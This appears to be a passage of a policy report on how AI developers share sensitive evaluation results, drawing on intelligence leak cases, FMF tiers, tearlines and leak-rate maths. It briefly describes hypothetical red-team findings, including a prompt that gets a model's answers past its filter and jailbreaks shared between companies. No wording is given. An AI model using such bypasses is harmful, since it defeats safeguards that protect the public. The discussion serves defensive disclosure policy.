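- In July or August 2022 someone saw him reading intelligence reports and told his supervisor, who made no written record.
- On 15 September a colleague saw him copying information onto a sticky note. Supervisors told him to shred it, but nobody checked what it said or whether he had done so.
- On 25 October he asked such detailed questions at a briefing that leaders wondered where he had got his information. They ordered him to stop his "deep dives".
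- On 30 January 2023 a colleague caught him reading intelligence again.

Supervisors wrote memos about the last three incidents. No one approached the security officials until after the fourth, and they then received a heavily toned-down account and none of the memos. The inspectors concluded that three people had deliberately held back details they had a duty to report. Some in the unit had feared that security officials would "overreact". A proper report could have shortened the leak by several months, though the inspectors found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was posting anything online.

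MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023) reports that the wing's commander lost his post and that the Air Force gave the intelligence group's mission to other units.

Many people in the wing believed that a clearance and a login entitled them to read anything they could find. Need to know had little force there, partly because of how the government defines it. Under a 1995 executive order, the person who holds a document decides whether someone else needs it. On a network, readers open documents themselves, so nobody makes that decision. The unit added to the confusion by inviting its computer staff to weekly intelligence briefings to show them why their work mattered.

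Wide sharing helps explain how someone who maintained computers on Cape Cod could find such documents, but not why he still had access after his supervisors had caught him several times.

### Spies under the older rules

Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen did enormous damage while need to know was still the rule. Ames headed the counterintelligence branch of the CIA's Soviet division when he began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985. He named nearly every Soviet official secretly working for the CIA or the FBI, and the Soviet authorities executed at least ten of them. Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in February 2001 and handed over thousands of pages. He betrayed some of the same agents as Ames.

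Need to know offered little protection against Ames and Hanssen, because the most damaging information was part of their work. Both men also gave colleagues reasons for suspicion. Ames drank heavily and paid cash for a house he could not have afforded on his salary. Hanssen searched the FBI's computerised case files for his own name to find out whether anyone was investigating him, and officials did not routinely review such searches.

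The number of documents leaked is a poor measure of harm. Ames's list of names was far shorter than the files Manning leaked, but it quickly led to executions. At Manning's sentencing in 2013, the general who had led the Pentagon's review of the leaks testified that he knew of no one killed because of them, although they had exposed the names of people who helped American forces. The Congressional Research Service observed that an agent's identity can fit in a short document, or a spy can memorise it. A prompt that gets past an AI model's filters can also be short enough to memorise.

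### How many readers, and how much each can take

The number of people with access affects the chance that at least one of them will be disloyal or careless, while the amount each person can reach and copy affects how much a single leaker can take. People who argue about these cases often confuse the two, but an agency can change one without changing the other.

Kennedy told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the State Department had posted some 250,000 cables to the SIPRNet database. Over the same period, it had sent 2.4 million to more than 65 agencies through other systems, matching each cable to subjects the agency had asked for. The mass leak came from the database, where one login gave access to all of them. Kennedy had an obvious interest in defending his department's own system, and the lack of a known mass leak from that system doesn't prove that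 it was safe. Still, the comparison is evidence against the idea that the amount of sharing was to blame.

There are few administrators, but each can reach a great deal. An official who counted only authorised readers would have overlooked Snowden and Teixeira, who did not need to read intelligence for their work as administrators. An AI company could make the same mistake with an evaluation file if it argued for weeks over which ten outside experts should see a summary but overlooked the engineer who maintains the server and can copy every transcript on it.

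An agency can also let many people search and read a collection while allowing very few to copy it in bulk. The agents investigating the Cole bombing, for example, needed a wide search to find the Kuala Lumpur photographs, but they did not need to copy the whole archive. This approach works for large collections but does little for a secret short enough to remember. Protecting that kind of secret depends much more on limiting how many people learn it.

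### The controls

Agencies responded mostly by limiting what each person could take and by monitoring what people did. In October 2011 President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 on the security of classified networks. It made agency heads responsible for both sharing and protecting the information on those networks, and required each to appoint a senior official to oversee both. The WMD Commission had proposed something similar in 2005. Each agency also had to create a programme to detect insider threats, meaning people who might misuse their authorised access. Minimum standards, which included monitoring users on classified networks, followed in November 2012, after Snowden had begun his mass downloads in July.

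The Defense Department had moved faster on portable media. By March 2011 it had disabled copying to discs and drives on about 88% of its SIPRNet machines. Most of the others were in war zones, where staff copied files at designated terminals under a rule requiring a second person to take part. Software was to report every copy and every unauthorised attempt. Ferguson told the senators that troops could work as fast as before, but gave no measurements.

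An audit log records who opened or copied what, and software can search it for odd behaviour. The NSA had developed an inexpensive tool for this that could run on software the Defense Department already used. Takai and Ferguson wrote that commercial products could do much more but were costly even on small, uniform networks. With either kind of tool, the people who set the alarms have to know what is normal for each job, and heavy copying looked normal for someone in Snowden's job.

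Role-based access limits what people can see on a network according to their job. The Defense Department planned to give all 500,000 SIPRNet users a smart card that proved their identity. Takai and Ferguson expected the next step to be harder, because the department would have to list the many roles and decide what each should see. A financial analyst could lose access to intelligence, they wrote, but an intelligence analyst would still need "enormous amounts of data". Collins supported role-based access but warned that narrow roles could bring back the old barriers to sharing.

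The table gives a rough judgement, based mainly on the official inquiries, of what each control would have done in the three cases.

| Control | Manning | Snowden | Teixeira |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copying to discs or drives | Would have stopped the bulk copying to CDs | Would have stopped him or greatly reduced the amount | Little effect, because he typed out text and took paper home |
| Second person for each transfer | Strong effect | Strong effect | None without a similar rule for printing |
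| Alarms for unusual activity | Probably strong, given the volume | Weak for bulk transfers, stronger for misuse of download tools | Possible, if the alarms had covered reading and printing |
| Access by role | Would have removed most of the cables but fewer of the war reports | Partial, because he also used colleagues' credentials | Strong, if maintenance staff could not open reports |
| Prompt reports to security officials | Uncertain | Uncertain | Could have ended the leak months earlier |

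No single control does well in all three columns. Alarms come closest, but only if someone has thought about each job in advance.

### Whether the controls worked, and what they cost

The NSA began 40 security measures after Snowden's disclosures. In August 2016 the Department of Defense Inspector General published an audit of seven that auditors considered especially important. The agency had carried out two effectively and two in part. It had sorted its administrators into tiers and removed privileges from people who did not need them. The auditors found that it had not effectively reduced the overall number of privileged users, although FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) describes the changes as a cut in the number of administrators. They also found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people authorised to transfer data with portable media, or fully introduced the technology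 to monitor privileged users. At three sites they saw unlocked server racks.

Part of the trouble was that the NSA lacked a baseline. Motherboard reports that when Snowden left, the agency had no reliable list of who had privileged access or who was allowed to use portable media.

Nobody can count the leaks that these controls prevented. Teixeira's case weakly suggests that limits on copying help, because he typed out passages and carried paper home, and he took a tiny fraction of what Manning and Snowden did. But he was showing off to a chat group and may never have wanted a whole archive. His case also shows that an administrator could still read material far beyond his duties ten years after Snowden.

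The clearest setback to sharing came in November 2010, when the State Department cut off SIPRNet's access to the cable database. Kennedy (2011), in *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks*, explained that the database remained on JWICS, which has fewer users, and that the department still sent cables to more than 65 agencies. He told the senators that the department held nothing back. That was true for agencies as a whole, but a soldier or analyst with only SIPRNet could no longer search for a cable that nobody had thought to send. No one at the hearing estimated how often such searches had been useful, so the harm from the withdrawal is hard to judge.

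Kennedy described a possible compromise, much like the catalogue the WMD Commission had proposed. Cleared staff could search an index by keyword and see details such as a cable's subject line. They would apply through their own agency to read the text. This would add a delay, and staff could miss a cable they needed if its subject line was vague.

Other effects are harder to trace to the controls themselves. Kennedy said that some foreign governments had become less willing to confide in American diplomats, which was an effect of the leak. Corin Stone, the intelligence agencies' head of information sharing, thought the main effect inside government was that people worried whether their information would be safe. She argued that better protection would make them more willing to share. Dealing with the damage from Snowden appears to have cost much more than most of the missing controls would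 have. The House committee estimated in 2016 that the government had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it and would eventually spend billions.

### Disagreement over the lesson

Representative Mike Rogers, who chaired the House intelligence committee, said in January 2011 that "need-to-share got us into trouble with WikiLeaks". He still supported sharing among agencies and wanted "smart access" tied to each user's identity. A critic within the diplomatic service complained in The Foreign Service Journal (2011) that a caption marking cables for wide distribution had given them a "ridiculously large" audience. The critic asked whether those cables were relevant to terrorism, and whether anyone had weighed the risks before posting them.

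Senators Collins and Joseph Lieberman, who had written the 2004 reform act, feared that agencies would go back to hoarding information. Lieberman argued for narrow fixes rather than broad cuts in sharing. The Markle Task Force, a private group whose proposals had influenced the reforms, also told the committee that WikiLeaks was no reason to share less about terrorism. All three were defending policies they had helped to create, but the record of the cables gives their argument some support.

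Michael Hayden, who had run both the NSA and the CIA, told The Cipher Brief that one could clearly link the agencies' vulnerabilities to how they had answered their critics after 9/11. He said that sharing more was the right direction, but that nobody had required the agencies to "do it stupidly" and they should have taken more care.

His view fits Manning's case very well. The Defense Department had good reasons to give analysts more to read, but poor reasons to let them copy so much without setting off an alarm. The view fits Snowden and Teixeira less well, because they had access through their jobs maintaining the systems, which had little to do with sharing policy.

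The Congressional Research Service suggested in 2011 that agencies may not have to choose between need to know and need to share, since they must always share with people who have a genuine need. That resolves cases where the need is clear, but the two rules still lead to different decisions about an analyst who cannot yet show a need.

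## Deciding which part of a result goes to whom

An AI company can often split an evaluation file instead of applying need to know or need to share to all of it. For example, it might publish an uplift study's sample size but restrict the transcripts to a few staff. It still has to decide who gets each part, and the leading US developers have drafted guidelines for doing this with biological results.

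### The FMF's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides an evaluation into 18 items and sorts them into tiers. A company would publish the items in Tier 1. It would share those in Tier 2 within trusted networks, which include government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and key vendors. Items in Tier 3 would go only to those who have to guard against the model's risks, such as its developer and sometimes a government agency. These guidelines are general recommendations and are not binding.

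| Item | Usual tier | What the FMF recommends | Does the tier depend on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research question | 1 | State it without revealing a hazardous threat model | No |
| Scientific domain | 1 | Name the field, and perhaps a sub-field such as virology | Partly |
| General methods | 1 | Say whether it was a benchmark, red-team exercise or trial, and show one benchmark question without hazardous details | No |
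| Methods for public benchmarks | 1 | Report them in full | No |
| Participants | 1 | Describe their knowledge of biology and experience with AI | Partly |
| Models tested | 1 | Name them, without drawing attention to especially vulnerable ones | Yes |
| Example tasks | 1 | Publish harmless ones | Yes |
| Analysis method | 1 | Explain how the numbers came about | Yes |
| Main findings | 1 | Give accuracy, human performance and the general level of risk | Yes |
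| Results on public benchmarks | 1 | Report them in full | No |
| Limitations | 1 | Admit low statistical power, bias and similar problems | No |
| Full threat model | 2 | Share it with trusted contacts, or keep it mostly private if the threat is very large | Yes |
| Detailed methods | 2 | Share the research design and sensitive datasets | No |
| Detailed interpretation | 2 | Discuss what the results imply about real harm | Yes |
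| Elicitation methods | 2 | Share the extra tools and training that testers gave the model | Yes |
| Specific vulnerabilities | 3 | Tell only people who have a decision to make about them | Yes |
| Training data | 3 | Keep private the data that made the model better at biology | No |
| Private datasets | 3 | Share them only with developers, evaluators or security agencies that need them | No |

"Partly" marks two items that normally stay in Tier 1, though footnotes let evaluators keep them vague if the result is sensitive. The tiers of eight other items depend more directly on the result. For example, a company would normally publish its main findings, but a finding that confirms a specific new threat may be too sensitive to publish. Items can also become more open. For instance, a company might share a vulnerability more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

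The FMF's advice on naming models is inconsistent. It would name a model that is already public, even if this adds to the hazard, because outside security experts could then help fix the problem. But it also advises against publishing the name of any model with a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. A company whose public model did badly in a test could cite this advice either to name the model or to withhold its name.

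Changing the tier according to the result can also give the result away. If a company publishes example tasks whenever a test is reassuring, readers can guess that a result was worrying when the examples are missing. The company would reduce this problem if it decided before the test which items to publish regardless of the outcome. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* acknowledges that its headline result creates an attention hazard. It reports the result anyway, giving totals but no operational detail, arguing that concealment would hold back better safeguards.

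The type of study is a poor guide to how dangerous its details are. The FMF would keep the detailed methods of uplift studies private or within trusted networks, but Hong and colleagues used harmless stand-in tasks and published their methods at length. A company would therefore do better to read each document before assigning it a tier.

The tiers also don't specify whether recipients may pass an item on. Cybersecurity teams use a common set of labels for this, the Traffic Light Protocol, which Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues describe in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. White means that anyone may have the information, green limits it to closely trusted people, amber limits it to those with a need to know, and red forbids passing it on. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes another useful addition, that researchers who withhold something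 publicly register that they have done so and why. Outsiders would then know what to ask for, much as with the catalogue of secret collections that the WMD Commission wanted.

### The dispute over elicitation

The FMF's experts disagreed most clearly about elicitation methods, which the guidelines call "model enhancements". Many wanted companies to publish them. Publication would let other evaluators reproduce a score, but it could also help attackers. The experts did not agree enough to put the methods in Tier 1, so the FMF put them in Tier 2. It suggested that companies might still publish the hours spent or general principles, such as whether the model could use tools.

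The number of hours spent testing a model is well worth publishing, because a model that fails after 1,000 hours of skilled effort is much more reassuring than one that fails after two. But the number doesn't show how good the effort was, since a team can spend 1,000 hours on poor prompts.

The danger in publishing a method depends on how much it adds to what attackers can already find. If testers used a popular agent program with its ordinary settings, attackers would learn almost nothing from its name. An unpublished technique that doubles a model's success rate could be more useful to them than anything else in the file. Companies could publish the ordinary methods and restrict the unusual ones, which would give critics much of what they need.

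### When a company says its model cannot help

Some experts told the Frontier Model Forum that a company should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability than when it finds one. They meant claims that support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They reasoned that outsiders need details to check such a claim, and that the results of a test that found no dangerous ability should be less useful to an attacker. If a model had crossed a danger threshold, the company might publish little more than the overall level of risk.

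The need for checking is the stronger reason. A company usually wants to release its model, so it gains from a finding that the model lacks a dangerous capability, and it has little incentive to look for mistakes in that finding. Recruiting too few people or writing poor prompts can easily produce such a finding by accident. Readers could discount Reflection's claim about novices only because Reflection had published the number of participants. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also notes that a model may fail to answer a dangerous question because it lacks the knowledge or because its standing instructions forbid an answer, and that outside evaluators may be unable to tell which without knowing how the developer configured it.

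The argument about hazard is weaker because it holds only if the claim is correct. If the testers missed an ability, a full account of their tasks could help a more skilful attacker find it. Even a correct claim covers only one model, and the same tasks and threat model might help someone with next year's model. Wasil and colleagues point out that a company can still publish withheld information later, but cannot undo publication.

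Findings of danger need checking too. A mistaken finding could lead a government to restrict a useful model, or DNA companies to spend money on pointless screening. But most of the people who would act on such a finding are in the trusted networks and can ask for details there.

The argument therefore supports publishing more about a test's strength, such as the number and skills of participants, the hours of elicitation and the smallest effect the test could reliably detect. It does not support publishing transcripts or a full threat model.

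Outside reviewers could read sensitive test materials in confidence. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a rule for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, drawing partly on STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations. Authors would publish their test materials if safe, and otherwise show them to a confidential panel or approved auditors. If they could do neither, they could mention the result but could not use it to claim that a model was below a danger threshold or fit for release.

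The proposal covers papers at one conference, but companies could apply the same rule to their own claims. The rule would affect them most in the most dangerous areas. Vishwarupe and colleagues give live tests of uplift for weapons of mass destruction as an example of material that may be too sensitive for any outside review. A company with such a test could still use a reassuring result internally, but the public could reasonably give little weight to a claim that nobody outside the company has checked.

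### Tearlines

Intelligence agencies have a standard way of writing one finding in several versions, called the tearline. Aftergood (2012) explains in *DNI Directive Promotes Use of “Tearline” Documents* that the shareable part can be torn off, literally or figuratively. The 2004 reform act named tearlines as a way of putting information in its most shareable form. In September 2012, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued detailed rules in *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a directive that uses "tearline" to mean the shareable version itself.

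A tearline might have helped the FBI agents investigating the attack on the USS Cole, who never saw the CIA reports that identified Khallad. It could have told them that a source was 90 percent certain Khallad was in one of the Kuala Lumpur photographs, and left out who the source was and how officers met him.

Under the 2012 directive, a tearline must give facts and judgements consistent with the original report. It may leave out sources, operational details and several other kinds of sensitive information. Staff at another agency can request a version for a particular audience and propose the wording. The agency that wrote the report generally has seven days to answer, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent. If it refuses, it must give reasons, and the requester can appeal. When agencies restrict a report, a related ODNI directive, *ICD 710*, requires them to separate the report's sources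 and methods from its substance where appropriate.

AI companies could copy much of this procedure. A DNA company that received a vague warning could then ask a named person for a more useful version and expect an answer within a week. The consistency rule would be especially valuable, because it would prevent a public summary from saying that a model gives no help when the full report says the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Agencies must also say how credible the source is for some unconfirmed threats inside the United States, using "undetermined" if they cannot tell. A company could similarly label a red-team finding that nobody had repeated.

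The directive does not provide for an outside check that a tearline matches its original, and Aftergood noted that it does not explicitly cover versions for the public. Biological findings are also harder to divide. A report that a suspect has a US visa is useful without saying how the agency found out, but a biological warning may be useless unless it names the dangerous step, which an attacker would also want to know.

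In such cases, sending different versions to different people works better than writing one safe version for everyone. Wasil and colleagues describe how scientists who discovered a highly lethal nerve toxin in 2012 left its genetic sequence out of their first publication but gave the sequence to colleagues so that work on an antitoxin could start quickly.

Microsoft did something similar after its researchers used AI to redesign known toxins in computer simulations. Most of the redesigned toxins looked likely to get past the software that DNA companies use to screen orders. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, the team worked discreetly for ten months and sent a fix to DNA companies around the world. It then published a paper in *Science* in October 2025. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that other scientists have to apply for the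 sensitive data and methods through a tiered-access system that Microsoft set up with IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit.

### An invented biological result

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model with 200 beginners, who attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task. Half have the model and half have a search engine. With the model, 45 of 100 succeed, compared with 30 of 100 with the search engine, a difference of 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 28). Most of the gain comes at one step, where the model is good at explaining why an attempt has failed. The testers also find a prompt wording that gets these explanations past the model's filter.

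The developer could divide the file like this:

| Part | Recipients | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Headline judgement | Everyone | People can ask what the company did about the result, and the headline does not name the step |
| Overall scores | Everyone, with the interval and number of participants | Readers can see that the effect might be small or large |
| Scores for each step | Safety staff and government testers | These scores show where the model helps most |
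| Threat model | An outline for everyone, and the full version for government testers and security agencies | "An untrained person working alone" is enough to interpret the scores |
| Tasks | One harmless example for everyone, and the full set for evaluators who will repeat the test | If the developer published the full set, later models could learn the answers in training |
| Elicitation method | Hours and general approach for everyone, and details for evaluators who will repeat the test | Evaluators need the details to get a comparable result |
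| Transcripts | A few named staff and government specialists, who read them on the developer's computers | They contain the nearest thing to instructions |
| Filter weakness | The staff who will fix it, and other developers if their filters may share it | Anyone could memorise the wording and use it at once |

The outline of the threat model may be useful to other people. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested that a risk model's structure often helps others more than its exact numbers, which can be more sensitive and may not apply elsewhere.

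DNA companies need a separate version. They need to know which orders to check more closely, and enough of the reason to recognise a variation, but they have no use for the 45% success rate or the prompts. The developer would probably need help from government biologists to write this version, and could mark it amber so that only screening staff saw it. If the step didn't involve ordering DNA, these companies wouldn't need a separate version.

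### An invented cyber result

Suppose a model attacks a test network that includes a widely used file-transfer program. In 7 of 20 attempts, it takes over the server through a flaw that nobody has reported.

The program's maker should hear about the flaw on the same day. It needs to know where the flaw is, which versions have it and how to reproduce the attack, and it may want the attack code to test a repair. It does not need the prompts or the agent software. The most dangerous pages in the file therefore go to an outside company at once, because that company can fix the flaw.

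Hospitals and other organisations that run the program need instructions, such as which update to install or which feature to switch off, but they don't need to know how the attack works. Before a repair exists, a broad warning could draw attackers to the program, so the maker might delay the warning unless there is a good workaround or someone is already using the flaw. Security agencies would need a description of the traces the attack leaves in a server's records to check whether anyone is using it.

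Government testers and other developers need to know that a model found and used an unknown flaw in 7 of 20 attempts, and how much time and computing this took. The name of the flawed program makes little difference to them. The model's developer could publish the same summary.

Once most users had installed the fix, the description of the flaw would be nearly harmless. The elicitation method could still help someone find another flaw, so the developer would have reason to restrict it for longer.

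A developer may also worry about being sued if it reports a problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that workshop participants suggested legal protection for companies that disclose risks early.

### How many readers

A rough calculation can help a company decide how many people should get a given part. Suppose each reader has the same small chance p of leaking it within a year, and that readers act independently. With N readers, the expected number of leaks is Np, and the chance of at least one leak is

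1 − exp(−Np).

If p is 0.001, or one in a thousand, the chance is about 2% with 20 readers and about 64% with 1,020.

Suppose a leak of the full file would do 100 units of harm. Twenty people already have the file, and giving it to 1,000 more would do 15 units of good. The extra readers would raise the chance of a leak by about 62 percentage points, which adds about 62 units of expected harm, for an expected net harm of about 47 units.

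The company could instead send the 1,000 people a redacted version that does 10 units of good and only 5 units of harm if it leaks. The expected harm is then about 3 units, so the net benefit is about 7. With these numbers, the redacted version is worth sending whatever the value of p, because even a certain leak would do less harm than the good done by sharing it.

Giving the full file to only some of the 1,000 people may be better still. At this leak rate, each new reader of the full file adds about 0.1 units of expected harm, while the average reader adds 0.015 units of good. Suppose, though, that 50 of them, perhaps those who can repair something, account for 12 of the 15 units of good. Giving the full file to those 50 would add about 5 units of expected harm, for a net gain of about 7. The other 950 could still have the redacted version.

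The choice between the full file and the redacted version depends heavily on p. The next table keeps the other numbers the same and adds two much lower leak rates from a study of conspiracies.

| Yearly chance that a reader leaks | Chance of a leak with 1,020 readers | Net effect of sending 1,000 people the full file | Net effect of sending them the redacted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 64% | −47 | +7 |
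| 0.000245 | 22% | −7 | +9 |
| 0.000004 | 0.4% | +15 | +10 |

At the lowest rate, sharing the full file with everyone is best. With these numbers, the full file does better than the redacted version only if p is below about one in 18,500.

### Where the low leak rates come from

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that a huge conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, would soon come to light. He worked backwards from three real secrets that had come out. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each one came out, and calculated the implied p.

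Grimes got about 0.000004 for the NSA surveillance that Snowden revealed, counting 30,000 people over six years. He got almost the same figure for the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, by counting 6,700 people over 25 years. For a scandal over faulty forensic science at the FBI, he counted 500 people over six years and got 0.000245, about 60 times the NSA figure.

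Grimes used the lowest leak rate in his main results to be generous to conspiracy theorists, since a low rate makes a secret easier to keep. A company deciding whether to share a file should err toward a higher rate, because a low one makes sharing look safe.

Grimes's headcounts are also a serious weakness. His figure of 30,000 was the NSA's entire workforce, and he accepted that the number who knew about the programme was probably much lower. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that only hundreds of people, or even tens, may have known. If 300 people knew, Grimes's method gives a leak rate of about 0.0004, and sending the full file to the 1,000 extra readers in the example would lose about 18 units. The redacted version would do better than the full file if fewer than about 2,300 of the NSA's staff had known.

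Another flaw biases the estimated leak rate upward instead. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes studied only secrets that came out. Nobody can count the secrets that were kept, but including them would lower the rate. Hagen also argues that the three cases are too few and too different to support a general figure. The researchers in the Tuskegee study, for example, had published their work in medical journals.

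Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed these secrets had not taken part in the conspiracies. This objection matters less to an AI company, which has to worry about anyone who can read the file. But all three cases involved wrongdoing, and a person who leaks out of conscience has little motive to publish a way around a model's filter, though someone who wants money or attention might do so.

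Robbins also found an error in the mathematics, which Grimes (2016) fixed in *Correction*. The error affected only groups whose size changes over time, so the estimates of p stand. Grimes's formula also differs slightly from the simpler one above, because its expected number of leaks never exceeds one a year. With p at 0.001, the chance of a leak among 1,020 readers is 47% under his formula instead of 64%, but wide sharing is still the worse choice in the example.

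Leaks from US networks offer a rough comparison. SIPRNet had at least 400,000 users around the time of Manning's leak, so the rate in 2010 was at most one mass leak per 400,000 users, which is below even Grimes's lowest figure. But this counts only mass leaks that became public, and the users had clearances and risked prison. An outside expert who carelessly forwards an email may have no clearance and face no risk of prison. For such readers, p could well be much higher, though there are no good data.

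Both formulas treat readers as independent and alike. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, in which Grimes restates his corrected model, keeps the assumption of independence. If all 1,020 people read a file on the same server, one break-in could expose it however many readers there are. A reader who shows the file to colleagues adds readers whom nobody has counted. The formulas also ignore differences in how much each reader can take.

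The formula is therefore most useful for finding out which guess affects the decision. A company can try several values of p, and if the redacted version is better at every plausible value, the company does not need to know the true one.

### Oak Ridge and the cost of telling too few

Estimating the risk of leaks can also make it easy to forget how much harm leaving people out may do. During the Second World War, the US Army tried to confine knowledge of the atomic bomb to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed it. Staff at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were learning to separate and purify uranium for the bomb. Their senior managers knew roughly what the plant was for, but most workers did not.

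In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman recalls how this nearly caused a disaster. Emilio Segrè, his senior colleague at Los Alamos, insisted on visiting Oak Ridge because its staff kept measuring the uranium incorrectly. There Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and asked if they would handle the purified material the same way. They said they would. Too much purified uranium in one place can start a chain reaction that gives off deadly radiation.

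The Army believed there was no danger because its officers knew how much uranium a bomb required, and the plant would never hold that much purified uranium. They did not know that water slows neutrons, the particles that keep a chain reaction going, and so makes them far more effective. According to Feynman, about a hundredth of that amount could be dangerous in solution.

Scientists at Los Alamos worked out safe quantities, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. He found the situation was worse than Segrè had reported, because large stacks of boxes stood on both sides of the same wall. A colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman answered that it was "impossible for them to obey a bunch of rules" they did not understand, and the colonel let him explain. The staff then began making their own calculations, and engineers redesigned the plant.

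Feynman told the story from memory and to entertain, and nobody can know whether an accident would have happened. Still, his account shows a problem that a leak calculation leaves out. The officers who controlled the information could not judge who needed it because they lacked a crucial fact themselves. People recognized the danger only after someone who knew the physics saw how the staff worked. An AI developer may know just as little about how a DNA company checks its orders. Before the developer writes a version for that company, someone who has read the full file should talk to the people who do the screening.

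The staff at Oak Ridge needed an explanation because, with rules alone, they would not have known what to do when the plant changed. They did not need to know how to design a bomb, however. As Feynman describes it, he taught them how neutrons behave and how to keep the material safe.

He also recalls young technicians at Los Alamos who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had solved three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them about the project, they solved nine in three months. He credits the explanation, though he had also just replaced a supervisor who had stopped paying attention to the work.

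Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the laboratory's secrets to the Soviet Union. He had learned them through his own work on the bomb, so keeping the staff at Oak Ridge ignorant did nothing to stop him.

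## Sharing results between AI companies

In the invented biological example, the developer would warn rivals whose filters might have the weakness it found. Real companies have several reasons not to share such findings.

### What rivals gain and what the finder pays

A jailbreak, a prompt or technique that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, is the easiest finding for a rival to use because the rival can try it on its own models right away. Companies also benefit from hearing about attackers, since someone banned by one company can open an account with another. Other developers can use a capability finding to decide what to test for, and by trying the elicitation method behind it, they may learn that they have underestimated their own models' capabilities.

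Suppose a company finds a jailbreak that also works on five rivals' models. Telling them would spare each rival 10 units of harm, but the finder would lose 4 units in staff time, legal advice and embarrassment, and gain nothing directly. The six companies together would be 46 units better off. The finder's incentive changes if companies suffer from each other's disasters, for example because legislators respond by regulating all of them. If the finder suffers a tenth as much as the rival from any harm to a rival, telling all five spares the finder 5 units, which is more than the 4 it loses by sharing.

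Sharing results can harm a company in ways that are hard to quantify. An elicitation method that brings out a model's skill at hacking may also improve its ordinary programming, so sharing it could help a competitor's product. A report that a filter failed is embarrassing and could be used in a later lawsuit as evidence that the company knew of the danger. The FMF warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability.

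### Antitrust law

AI companies often cite antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, as an obstacle to sharing results. Warning a rival about a jailbreak is very different from agreeing on prices, and Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (August 2026) presumes that the law already allows some sharing about AI risks. But company lawyers can't be sure how much, because the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, and a formal opinion from either agency often takes months. The agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *US Regulators Plan Guide for When Business Rivals Can Share Data* (2026).

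Sending information through a body such as the FMF does not remove the antitrust risk. That same month the Justice Department filed a statement in a lawsuit that accuses frozen potato producers of harming consumers by exchanging sensitive data through a benchmarking service. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the department argued competitors may be acting together even when a third party handles the exchange. In April a reporter asked Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the department's antitrust division, about cooperation between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He would not discuss their cooperation but called it "something that we monitor", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

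It is hard to tell how much the law prevents sharing, because most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's request for official guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation are legal, and Just Security reports that staff at leading developers often blame their lawyers' caution. A company may prefer blaming the law to admitting that it doesn't want to help a rival.

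The article supports the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bill that its writers advised on and that members of both parties introduced on 23 July 2026. The bill would protect companies that exchange information on six kinds of AI risk, including help with biological and cyber weapons, if they could prove they acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. It would also let them agree to delay a model after notifying the Justice Department, though such an agreement restrains competition far more than exchanging test results does. Senators had separately tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

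In October the Trump administration attacked a broader request from AI companies for an exemption that would have covered a coordinated slowdown. It called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). A law limited to exchanging findings would avoid most of that objection.

### The agreement of March 2025

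The FMF's members began in a small way. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had detected, the FMF helped to notify researchers at the other companies. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange more. The signatories are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

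- Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt its training data.
- Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate models, including information about who is behind them.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for instance in making biological weapons or attacking computer networks.

Most findings from dangerous capability evaluations belong in the last category, though a weakness in a filter belongs in the first. The agreement also allows recipients to use the information for only nine purposes, all tied to safety or security, such as evaluating models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. A company that received an elicitation method would not be allowed to use it to build a better commercial product. However, the sender would struggle to detect a breach, since engineers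 who have read about a useful technique cannot forget it.

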